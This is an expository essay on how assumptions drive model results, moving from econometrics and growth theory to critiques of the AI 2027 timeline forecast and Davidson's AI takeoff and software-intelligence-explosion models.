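So we also need to know how much the controls explain. Economists measure this with R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for. Let β₀ and R₀ be the estimate and R-squared without controls, and β₁ and R₁ the same figures with them. Rmax is the R-squared we would get if we could add everything relevant that is missing. Oster's approximate formula is

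corrected effect ≈ β₁ − δ × (β₀ − β₁) × (Rmax − R₁)/(R₁ − R₀)

where δ compares how strongly the missing variables and the controls are related to the treatment, here education. Equal selection means δ = 1.

Suppose the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.48 when we add controls, with Rmax at 0.5 and equal selection. If the controls raise R-squared from 0.10 to 0.40, the missing variables can explain at most another 0.10 of the variance, a third of what the controls explained. We subtract a third of 0.02 from 0.48, and the corrected effect is about 0.47. If the controls raise R-squared only from 0.10 to 0.11, the missing variables can explain another 0.39, which is 39 times what the controls explained. We subtract 39 × 0.02 = 0.78 from 0.48, and the corrected effect is about −0.30. A published table would show the same reassuring drop from 0.50 to 0.48 in both cases.

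Oster examined 76 results from 27 well-cited papers that used this kind of argument. Only two of the papers mentioned how much of the outcome their controls explained.

The correction depends heavily on Rmax, which nobody observes. Oster suggests setting it at 1.3 times R₁, a rule she chose because at least 90% of results in a sample of randomised studies would survive it. With the weak controls in our example, Rmax becomes 0.143 instead of 0.5, and the corrected effect rises from −0.30 to about 0.41. The rule assumes that when the controls explain little, the missing variables can't explain much either. That is sensible if wages depend mostly on luck, but much less so if the researcher measured the wrong variables.

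Oster also warns that the simple formula rests on restrictive assumptions and is better for building intuition than for final estimates. An estimate can have a large bias even if adding controls doesn't change it. In that case β₀ − β₁ is zero, so the simple formula makes no correction.

The common use of her full method can also overstate how robust a result is. Economists report how large δ would have to be to reduce an effect to zero, and treat the result as robust if that value is above 1. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022; Alexandre Poirier, not the Dale Poirier of the 1998 paper) shows that the effect can change sign at a much smaller δ. The full method involves a cubic equation, which can have several solutions, so the corrected effect can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.

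In data from a study of how social clubs and associations contributed to the rise of the Nazi party, δ had to reach −32 before the effect could be zero. But at a δ of 0.586, the effect could be negative and of the same order of magnitude as the original estimate. Masten and Poirier proved that the δ needed to reverse the sign never exceeds 1 without a further assumption limiting the size of the bias. Whether this result counts as robust therefore depends on whether the economist tests for a zero effect or a reversed sign.

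### Saving and growth in the Solow model

Some economic results don't depend on a particular input, and anyone can check why on paper. The best known is from Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, in which the share of income a country saves doesn't affect its long-run growth rate.

In the model, a country invests what it saves, and investment adds to its capital, meaning its machines and buildings. Let k be capital per worker and y income per worker, both divided by the level of technology. Income is y = k^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. The saving rate is s. Capital wears out at rate d, the workforce grows at rate n and technology improves at rate g, so the yearly change in k is

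s × k^α − (n + g + d) × k

Saving adds less and less as k grows, while the capital needed to keep k from falling grows in step with it. Eventually the two balance, and k stops changing. Setting the expression to zero gives

y = (s/(n + g + d))^(α/(1 − α))

Since y is now constant, actual income per worker grows only as fast as technology, at rate g, whatever s is.

Suppose α is ⅓, the number of workers grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% and capital wears out by 5%. If the country doubles its saving rate from 20% to 40%, income per worker ends up 41% higher than it would have been. Growth in income per worker jumps from 2% to 4.7% a year, then falls back toward 2%, reaching 2.9% after 13 years and 2.1% after 50. Saving changes the level of income a great deal and changes growth for decades, so it is not a disconnected input.

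The growth regressions covered the 32 years from 1960 to 1992. In the example, growth averages 2.9% a year instead of 2% over the first 32 years after the change, so economists could find a strong correlation between investment and growth even if Solow's theorem were exactly true.

The theorem holds because returns to capital diminish. The AK model, a simple endogenous growth model, drops that assumption. Income is A × K, where K is total capital and A is a constant, so the thousandth machine adds as much income as the first. A defender might argue that capital includes knowledge, which doesn't have diminishing returns as machines do. Income per worker then grows at s × A − n − d forever. If A is 0.4, a country that saves 20% of its income grows by 2% a year and has the same ratio of capital to income as the Solow country, which also grows by 2%. If it doubles its saving, it grows by 10%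 a year permanently.

We can't determine which model is right from the years of steady 20% saving, since both fit those data equally well. We would need to observe the economy for long enough after saving changes. If α were 0.9, for example, returns would still diminish and the theorem would still hold, but growth would be 4.4% a year even 87 years after the country doubled its saving. The AK model would then be more useful for most practical purposes.

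Solow's model also takes the 2% growth in technology as given, and this sets the long-run growth rate, so in that sense the conclusion is built in. But the derivation shows that the result is independent of saving because of an assumption about returns to capital, so an economist who doubts the conclusion knows to look for evidence about those returns.

### Debt and the value of a firm

In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that, under certain conditions, the total value of a firm doesn't depend on how much it borrows. The result surprised many people in finance.

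Two firms each earn $100 a year. One has no debt, and the other owes $500 at 5% interest, so its shareholders receive $75. An investor who buys a tenth of the indebted firm's shares gets $7.50 a year. The investor could instead buy a tenth of the debt-free firm, borrow $50 at 5% and pay $2.50 in interest, which also leaves $7.50. If one of these two investments were cheaper, investors would buy it and sell the other until the prices matched. The debt-free firm must therefore be worth as much as the other firm's shares and debt together.

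The argument assumes that firms pay no taxes, that bankruptcy costs nothing, that investors can borrow as cheaply as firms, that everyone has the same information and that debt doesn't change how managers run the business. None of these is quite true, and companies do care how much they borrow. Economists kept the theorem because they can look for the reasons among the assumptions that fail.

With a 25% tax on profits after interest, for instance, the debt-free firm can pay its investors $75 a year. The indebted firm pays tax on only $75 of its $100, so its shareholders and lenders together receive $81.25. The extra $6.25 is the tax saved on interest, which gives firms a reason to borrow, while the cost of bankruptcy gives them a reason to limit how much. An economist who had only run a regression and found no link between debt and value would not have known to look at taxes or bankruptcy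 costs.

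## Why did the AI 2027 timeline model give similar dates from almost any starting point?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a leading AI company automates coding early in 2027 and, about a year later, has AI far better than the best humans at every mental task. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The scenario came with several supporting forecasts, one of which modelled when AI would automate coding and put 2027 among the most likely years. Critics soon found that the model's most likely year hardly changed even when they set the time horizon of current AI to 15 billionths of a second.

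### The forecast and its inputs

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to predict when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The AI doesn't have to be good at choosing what to research.

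They built two models. The simpler one extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. It uses horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. Its main inputs are below, with 80% intervals in brackets and task lengths in working time.

| Input | Eli Lifland | Nikola Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
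| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that doublings take equally long | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that doublings get slower | 10% | 10% |

The 4.5-month doubling time was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and a faster recent trend based on few data points. If growth was superexponential, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

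The computer drew a value for each input from its range, calculated a date, and repeated this many times to get a spread of dates. It also added a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted a little time because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. In the simulation, progress sped up as AI began to help with research, and slowed down from 2029, when the forecasters expected investment to stop growing so quickly.

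With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median date of August 2027. His overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside the model, had a median of 2030.

### Why the wait has a limit

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction α less than the one before. Then n doublings take

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = (T/α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

months. The last bracket is always below 1, so the total never reaches T/α, however many doublings AI needs. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the limit is 45 months.

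Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is about 250 working hours, or 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes. Getting there from 15 minutes requires about ten doublings, which take 29 months on the accelerating curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds nearly 36 doublings but only 15 months.

| Starting horizon | Wait for 250 hours if each doubling takes 10% less time | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
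|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 21 months | 27 months |
| 15 minutes | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 seconds | 37 months | 71 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 42 months | 116 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 206 months |

Dividing the starting horizon by 60 billion delays the date by 15 months if each doubling is faster than the last, and by more than 13 years if every doubling takes the same time. (The 45 months for steady doubling from 15 minutes is a coincidence.)

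The threshold has just as little influence. Lifland's was 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but it adds only about eight months to the wait from 15 minutes. After 45 months the horizon is infinite, and beyond that the formula stops making sense. In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, reported that it gave a complex number for the horizon in 2030. (titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist.)

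The date does respond to other inputs. Growth from 15 minutes to 250 hours takes 16 months if T is 2.5 months and 59 months if T is 9 months, the two ends of T's 80% interval. It takes 36 months if α is 5% and 20 months if α is 20%. But the April model fixed α at 10%, and titotal could find no explanation for that choice.

Lifland later replaced the fixed 10% with a range of values, and the median moved by only about a month. A range centred on 10% can leave the median almost unchanged even if α is important, because values above and below 10% shift the date in opposite directions.

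These waits are all measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The model then shortened them to account for AI's help with research, including in the runs with doublings of equal length. As titotal pointed out, this made even the "exponential" runs superexponential in calendar time.

### The median moved but the peak did not

Two people reran the published code with different starting horizons, meaning the length of task AI can currently do. The Reddit user mambo-12345, whom titotal credits, changed the horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Peter Johnson tried a range of horizons and told Lifland that the model was almost completely insensitive to them.

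Lifland disagreed at first. The medians in Johnson's graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, and these seemed to Lifland to be very different results. The most likely dates all fell around 2027 or 2028, but he thought this was reasonable because progress in the model slowed from about 2029.

Johnson and Lifland were looking at different outputs. With Lifland's inputs, 45 of every 100 runs used the accelerating curve. If all of those finished before any of the others, the median would be roughly the fifth-fastest of the remaining 55, most of which had equal doublings. That run would finish years later if the starting horizon fell to 15 nanoseconds, but the finish dates of the 45 accelerating runs would hardly change, so the peak of the distribution would stay in place. This is only a rough picture because the two groups overlap.

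If the forecasters had been less certain about the doubling time, the fastest of the 55 runs would have been even faster, and the median date could have moved earlier. Someone who saw only the median might then have mistaken greater uncertainty for evidence of faster progress.

Johnson also compared starts of 15 milliseconds and four hours in the accelerating runs alone, and considered the difference tiny. That is a little too strong, because with Lifland's threshold the waits are about 43 and 33 months before any help from AI research. But a gap of about ten months is still small for starting points almost a million times apart.

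Another commenter asked whether it was reasonable to give a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year if current AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Lifland agreed that this estimate was probably wrong. He said he would have thought rapid acceleration much less likely if AI had been so far behind, so his acceleration settings applied only to the actual horizon in 2025.

### The benchmark fit that never entered the simulation

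Lifland placed more weight on the second model. It first estimates when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and then how long AI will take to close several gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases.

The best AI scored about 0.6 on the five tasks Lifland and Jurkovic used. They called the benchmark saturated at 1.5, roughly what they expected from the best human. To estimate when AI would reach 1.5, they fitted a logistic curve to past scores, assumed the curve would level off at about 2.0, and got a date in 2026.

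In the code that titotal read, nothing used this curve, so the fit was a disconnected input, at least within the simulation. The simulation drew the saturation date from ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

At first titotal also accused the write-up of leaving out these ranges, but apologised because they appear in a table. titotal still thought the text implied that the fitted curve fed into the simulation. Lifland answered that the fit had informed the estimates. The write-up justified departing from the fit on the grounds that METR had reported no new record scores in early 2025. The two forecasters also gave different ranges, so they cannot both have simply copied the curve's result.

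Lifland's answer is plausible, but it makes the influence of the benchmark data impossible to check. Anyone can rerun the simulation with different scores, but that wouldn't show what range Lifland would have chosen if he had seen those scores in April 2025.

The April text, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, also reported a sensitivity test. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that changing the curve's ceiling hardly mattered, because a change of 0.25 moved the saturation date by only about half a year. But titotal noted that they had tried ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, all above the 1.5 that AI had to reach. If the ceiling were 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5.

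The ceiling's effect on the wait grows quickly as the ceiling approaches the threshold. If the score starts at 0.6 and the curve's growth rate stays the same, the wait is 12% shorter with a ceiling of 2.25 than with one of 2.0, 25% longer with 1.75, and twice as long with 1.55. Lifland and Jurkovic had calculated an average ceiling of 1.67 from estimates in the RE-Bench paper. This is just outside the range they tested and would make the wait 42% longer than a ceiling of 2.0 would. They later added the words "within this range" to their claim.

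When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling on scores, the result was a ceiling that AI had almost reached already. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when METR's reference solutions scored 1.0. They were right, and titotal didn't believe the result either. But whether the ceiling is above 1.5 matters much more than whether it is above 1.0, and the past scores weren't enough to determine that.

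A graph on the AI 2027 website had a similar problem. It showed past horizons and a curve rising towards a superhuman coder in 2027, but neither model had produced the curve. Lifland had drawn it as a simplified illustration, and a bug made it steeper in 2025 than he intended. The forecasters apologised and pointed out that the model's typical path rose more slowly in 2025 than the drawn curve, so comparing new AIs with the curve had made the forecasters' case look weaker than it was.

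### Why the forecasters expected acceleration

In late 2025, the forecasters replied to titotal in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed that their original arguments for superexponential growth were underdeveloped, but thought they should have given such growth more than 45% weight.

Their first argument is that horizons should eventually become infinite. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI that was better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity in finite time, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

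The April write-up was more doubtful, noting in a footnote that METR counts how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a human. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it did for METR's human testers, even a superhuman AI could have a finite horizon. In their reply, the forecasters considered this less likely because an AI much faster than a person would have time to correct its mistakes or try again.

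Even if horizons become infinite one day, they might double steadily for years first. Lifland's best guess was that the change would be gradual, with some acceleration visible well before the end. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the acceleration begins when horizons reach one hour or ten years, and the date of a superhuman coder depends on that.

The other argument is that later doublings should take less progress than earlier ones because they require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialised knowledge, but an AI that can handle a 1,000-year project can already plan, divide up work and notice its own mistakes, and it needs little more for a 2,000-year project. These general skills also help with many parts of a long task at once.

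titotal was sceptical, because AIs learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. An amateur with a few tutorials might manage a week-long coding job, but a year-long one usually needs someone with experience. titotal also asked what would cause the last doublings. On the accelerating curve, AI goes from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, which is hardly enough time to train a new model. AI-assisted research can't be the cause, since the model adds its effect separately.

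Lifland tried to test his intuition by writing down how hard he thought various doublings would be, before working out what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that the curve accelerated too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but he kept it because he found no equally simple curve that fitted better. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, he called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting with time horizons. By then he thought superexponential growth was about 90% likely.

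### Should a lower starting horizon mean slower doubling?

The forecasters also defended the result that had surprised Johnson, arguing that a doubling time of 4.5 months applied to AI with a 15-minute horizon. If growth is superexponential, a much shorter horizon should double more slowly, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise the first doubling time. Making both changes moves the whole curve to the right instead of restarting it from a lower point.

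If doublings take 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon and each one takes 10% less time than the last, then the first doubling from a 15-nanosecond horizon takes about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes takes around 159 years in total. On this reading, the date depends heavily on the starting horizon, and the critics got 45 months only because they changed the starting horizon without changing the doubling time to match.

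This answer works well for predicting what would happen in a world where AI is far less capable. It works less well if METR has mismeasured today's horizon. Suppose the true horizon in early 2025 was 1.5 minutes, and METR's figures were too high by the same factor for every AI. The doubling time would still be 4.5 months, because an error by a constant factor doesn't change it. The accelerating curve would then delay the predicted date by only five months, compared with 15 months if every doubling took equally long. Moving the curve to the right would delay the date by 19 months, but the first doubling would then take more than six months, which contradicts the measured trend.

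titotal had complained that the model treated the 15 minutes as exact, and the forecasters replied that allowing for uncertainty would make little difference. For the accelerating runs they were right, for the same reason that Johnson's reruns hardly moved.

In May 2025, Lifland had already changed how the model handled this, so that acceleration began immediately in only 25% of runs and became more likely as horizons grew. A delayed start, which titotal found strange, follows from the argument about skills, because that argument is much stronger for projects lasting years than for tasks lasting minutes.

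### What the corrections changed

The May update made several changes in response to Johnson's comments. Lifland estimated the effect of each on the median of the time-horizon model:

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later |
| Acceleration becomes more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about how much of progress comes from software | 3 months later |
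| Uncertainty about α | 1 month later |
| Larger starting share of progress from software | 1 month earlier |
| New forecasts for growth in the research workforce | none |
| New forecasts for growth in computing | none |

Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. Their separate effects don't add up exactly, because the simulations are random and the changes interact. The largest correction came from another structural assumption, about how much harder software research gets as the easy discoveries run out. New forecasts of computing growth had no visible effect on this median.

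titotal's critique then led the forecasters to a bug. The model was supposed to increase AI's contribution to research gradually. If AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the halfway figure should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. titotal had noticed the symptom by running the model backwards, which implied that AI research in the past had gone more slowly than it would have with no AI help at all.

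Fixing the bug added another nine months, bringing the median with Lifland's inputs to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The accelerating curve also matched past horizons better after the fix, although the forecasters said this was luck, because they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

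titotal objected to people making life decisions on the basis of such a model. The forecasters replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone choosing whether to go to law school, for example, pays a large cost now for a career that AI might disrupt. Refusing to estimate a date often means assuming in practice that it is far away. Physics offers much better evidence for its models, but in AI forecasting the alternative to a rough model is intuition, and they thought that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

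They also compared the scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can help armies prepare even if no real war would follow the script. They said that publishing the model let others see their reasoning and improve on it, and that people could check its predictions for the next few years to decide whether to revise the forecast. They added that large errors are common in this young field. They had offered payments for good criticism, and Johnson and titotal received $500 each.

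The episode supports much of this defence. Johnson could find the 45-month limit because the code was public, and the forecasters corrected their model within weeks. If they had published only an intuitive guess of 2027, nobody could have traced it to a 10% setting.

But a model can also make an intuition look better supported than it is. Johnson wanted the forecast to begin with the assumptions that largely determined its answer, along with tests of what happened when they changed. He did not object to its publication. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have made superexponential growth more prominent. The May update added graphs with acceleration switched off, and a later disclaimer said that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that even without built-in acceleration, the updated model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder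 by the end of 2027.

### Was the accelerating curve wrong?

The reruns showed that the accelerating curve accounted for much of the April forecast, especially its early peak, but not that the curve was wrong. If AI progress does accelerate like this, a model of it should give similar dates from very different starting horizons.

Past horizons provide little evidence about the shape of growth. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers and each growing faster than an exponential. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed with this demonstration. Lifland told AXRP that his belief in eventual acceleration was "not really sensitive to the past data", though he gave past data some weight when setting the strength of the acceleration.

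Steady doubling is also a choice of curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) explains that METR makes this choice when it fits a straight line to the logarithm of horizons. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead assume that horizons grow in proportion to the growth of computing. Using OpenAI's projections of its own computing, they found that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Their model assumes that AI cannot accelerate its own progress through better software alone, so its results can't count as evidence for that assumption.

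The data since April 2025 don't settle the matter either. Leaving out any speedup from AI-assisted research, the 80% horizon in November 2026 should have been about nine hours on the accelerating curve and about five hours with steady doubling every 4.5 months. The best AIs could reportedly handle tasks as long as a working week that month. This implies an 80% horizon of around eight hours, if the report refers to 50% success and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, as METR found in early 2025.

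That is closer to the accelerating curve, but steady doubling every 3.8 months would also produce it. The reported doubling time was still about 3.6 months, when on the accelerating curve it should have fallen to 2.6 months by then. These measurements are also too uncertain to distinguish five hours from nine.

By April 2028 the difference will be much larger. The accelerating curve predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 10,000 hours, or five working years, while steady doubling every 3.8 months predicts about 180 hours. Measurements could distinguish these predictions even if they were off by a factor of ten.

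## Which assumptions decide the result in models of AI takeoff?

The AI 2027 timeline model accelerated because its makers chose an accelerating curve. Takeoff models are usually meant to explain the acceleration by calculating how money, research and AI's own help with research drive progress. This requires many more assumptions, and the effect of some of them on the result is hard to see from the list of inputs.

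### From 20% of tasks to all of them

In 2023 Tom Davidson described one such model in a report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could do it profitably within a year. The calculation has four steps:

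1. Estimate how much computation would be enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task, using the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶ operations, which builds on an earlier report that compared AI with biological brains.
2. Estimate how much less would be enough for 20% of the tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times less, or 10³², though he finds any ratio from 10 to 100 million plausible. This ratio is the gap that AI has to cross during takeoff.
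3. Work out how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. It is the product of the money spent, the computation each dollar buys and the quality of the software. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending grows faster.
4. Add AI's help with research. If AI does half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Unlimited AI labour could raise output to at most eight times the original, because the remaining human tasks hold it back.

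The last two steps make a large difference to the answer.

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without AI's help | 8 years |
| Full model without AI's help | 12 years |
| Full model with AI's help | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

Davidson found that the length of takeoff depends most on the training requirement and the gap. Lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

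The evidence about the gap is weak. The link between brain size and IQ in people suggests a gap of about 100-fold. Davidson also guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements as big as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 needed about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, so two such improvements suggest a gap of about 100,000-fold. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected to averaging such figures. AI is far better at some tasks than others, so evidence that treats intelligence as a single scale can give only a lower bound. If all the figures are lower bounds, we should use the largest.

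The reviewer also questioned the model's structural assumption that better software multiplies the value of computation by the same factor at every scale. The transformer's advantage over an older type of neural network grew with the size of the training run. The reviewer estimated that if this pattern held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, one such improvement would be about 150 times as valuable as the model implies.

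### Harder final tasks, earlier automation

Suppose a forecaster still expects 10³² operations to be enough for 20% of tasks, but now thinks the hardest tasks will need a kind of training that uses much more computation. The forecaster therefore raises the model's top requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷. A critic who read the code found that this change makes early automation happen sooner, though it should have no effect on early automation.

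The code calculates the requirement for every share of tasks from the top requirement and the gap. For 5% of tasks, it divides the top requirement by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7 (about 1.36).

| Share of tasks | Top 10³⁶, gap 10⁴ | Top 10³⁹, gap 10⁷ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 1,000 times higher |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ | 19 times higher |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | none |
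| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 4.4 times lower |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 12 times lower |

AI then reaches 6% of tasks about 2.5 years sooner, and the investment boom starts 2.5 years sooner too, even though the forecaster has learned only that the hardest tasks are harder.

The effect also runs in the other direction. Suppose a trick lets AI go from 20% of tasks to all of them with no extra computation, so that 10³² operations are enough for everything. In the model, the wake-up then comes three years later, and full automation comes only a little over a year sooner. The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% depend only on the 20% requirement. In that version, the trick brings full automation forward by 3.4 years, and making the final tasks harder doesn't change the early dates.

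Davidson has suggested a reason for the link. If tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. This reasoning is sensible for someone who is unsure how widely tasks vary in difficulty in general, but it doesn't help with evidence about the hardest tasks alone, which the model has no input for.

The problem appears only when the top requirement and the gap change together. Raising the top requirement alone makes the 5% requirement 1,000 times higher, as expected. Raising the gap alone makes it about 12,000 times lower, also as expected, since a wider gap means that the easy tasks are easier. Davidson ranked the inputs by varying each one while holding the others fixed, which would not have revealed the problem. The reviewer asked for tests of pairs.

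### Can takeoff last more than ten years?

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson draws several lessons that he thinks hold even for people who reject the model. One is that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to develop.

He argues that AI progress is already fast and will probably be faster once AI can automate 20% of tasks. If ten years of that progress isn't enough to reach full automation, then full automation must be much harder than 20% automation. And 20% automation was a long way off in 2023, when AI earned less than $100 billion a year and probably couldn't readily automate even 1% of tasks.

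He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, which is a factor of about ten million over ten years. He also thinks that 10²⁷ operations would not be enough for 20% of tasks. By this argument, a takeoff of more than ten years would need a top requirement above 10³⁴. That is lower than his best guess of 10³⁶, so the argument alone does not make a long takeoff very surprising. The stronger claim comes from the model, where he found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years with a requirement below 10³⁸.

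The critic replied that changing one input while holding the rest fixed treats them as unrelated. Whatever makes the last tasks slow to automate may also limit AI's help with research. The critic showed this with another of Davidson's lessons, that for a given top requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. Widening the gap alone has that effect. But if the forecaster also makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck and stops AI from compensating for less training by thinking longer, takeoff gets slower and full automation arrives later.

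This objection is weaker against the 10,000 runs, because Davidson linked some of the inputs in them. For example, runs with a high training requirement tend to have a wide gap and slower growth in investment. Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, between 10% and 20% have a takeoff lasting more than ten years. With the lower median requirement of 10³¹, fewer than 10% do. So the lesson holds fairly well as a statement about probabilities, at least with the links Davidson chose.

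A more serious difficulty is that the model can't produce some long takeoffs. Suppose AI quickly automates the easy tasks, a shortage of good training data holds up the rest, and disappointed investors leave. Takeoff could then last decades even with a modest training requirement. But the model has no input for data, and its investors never lose interest once they have woken up to AI. Davidson lists the omission of data and the crude treatment of investment among the model's limitations. Forethought, a research organisation that has published his later work, partly answers the worry about data by pointing out that better software lets developers get the same abilities from less data as well as less computation.

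The ten-year lesson is a prediction about the world if "very hard" means requiring 10³⁸ operations, and that prediction relies on investment continuing to grow. If "very hard" means needing a great deal of further progress, the lesson is not a finding, because it follows from dividing the progress still needed by the rate of progress.

### When progress speeds itself up

In later work, Davidson starts where the first model ends, with AI that can do all AI research, and asks whether it could then keep improving its own software faster and faster without new chips. Researchers call this accelerating improvement a software intelligence explosion.

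*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a simple example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes 75% as long, and the total time for all the doublings never exceeds eight months. But if each doubling needs three times as many papers, the second takes three months and the third four and a half. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

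The same thing can be written as an equation. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed set of chips. Suppose it improves at the rate

S′ = c × S^(1 + k)

where c is a constant. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, g = c × S^k. If k is negative, growth slows as software improves. If k is zero, growth is exponential. If k is positive, growth gets faster and faster. Solving the equation from a starting level S₀ and growth rate g₀ gives

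S = S₀ × (1 − k × g₀ × t)^(−1/k)

When k is positive, the bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(k × g₀), and software becomes infinite.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a model in which k = p × (1 − 1/r), where r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and p measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up research. Since p is always positive, k is positive exactly when r is above 1.

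They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and their median guess is that full automation makes this eight times as fast, or once every 11 days. With their median p of 0.3 and no limit on how good software can get, the equation gives these results:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Doubling time after a year | Software becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
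| 0.4 | 37% longer | 125 days | never |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 30 days | never |
| 1.0 | the same | 11 days | never |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | – | 11 months |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | – | 3.1 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | – | 2.5 months |

The kind of outcome depends only on whether r is above or below 1. Someone who tried only values from 1.2 to 3.6 would always get an explosion within a year, while someone who tried only values from 0.4 to 0.8 would always see progress slow down. Changing p or the starting speed changes the dates but not the kind of outcome.

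Values of r just below and just above 1 are also hard to tell apart at first. After three months, software has doubled about seven times if r is 0.9 and about nine times if r is 1.1. After 20 months, it has doubled 35 times if r is 0.9 and become infinite if r is 1.1.

Progress that slows down can still be fast. With r at 0.8, software doubles about 19 times in the first year, compared with four times a year at the recent pace.

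Software can't improve without limit, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling and assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings. At their median values, acceleration therefore ends fairly early, and most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. They estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the distance to the ceiling is especially uncertain.

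### Which side of the threshold are we on?

The best data on r come from image recognition. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated r for image recognition at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Davidson and Houlden start from this figure and make five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
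| Techniques applied after training bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
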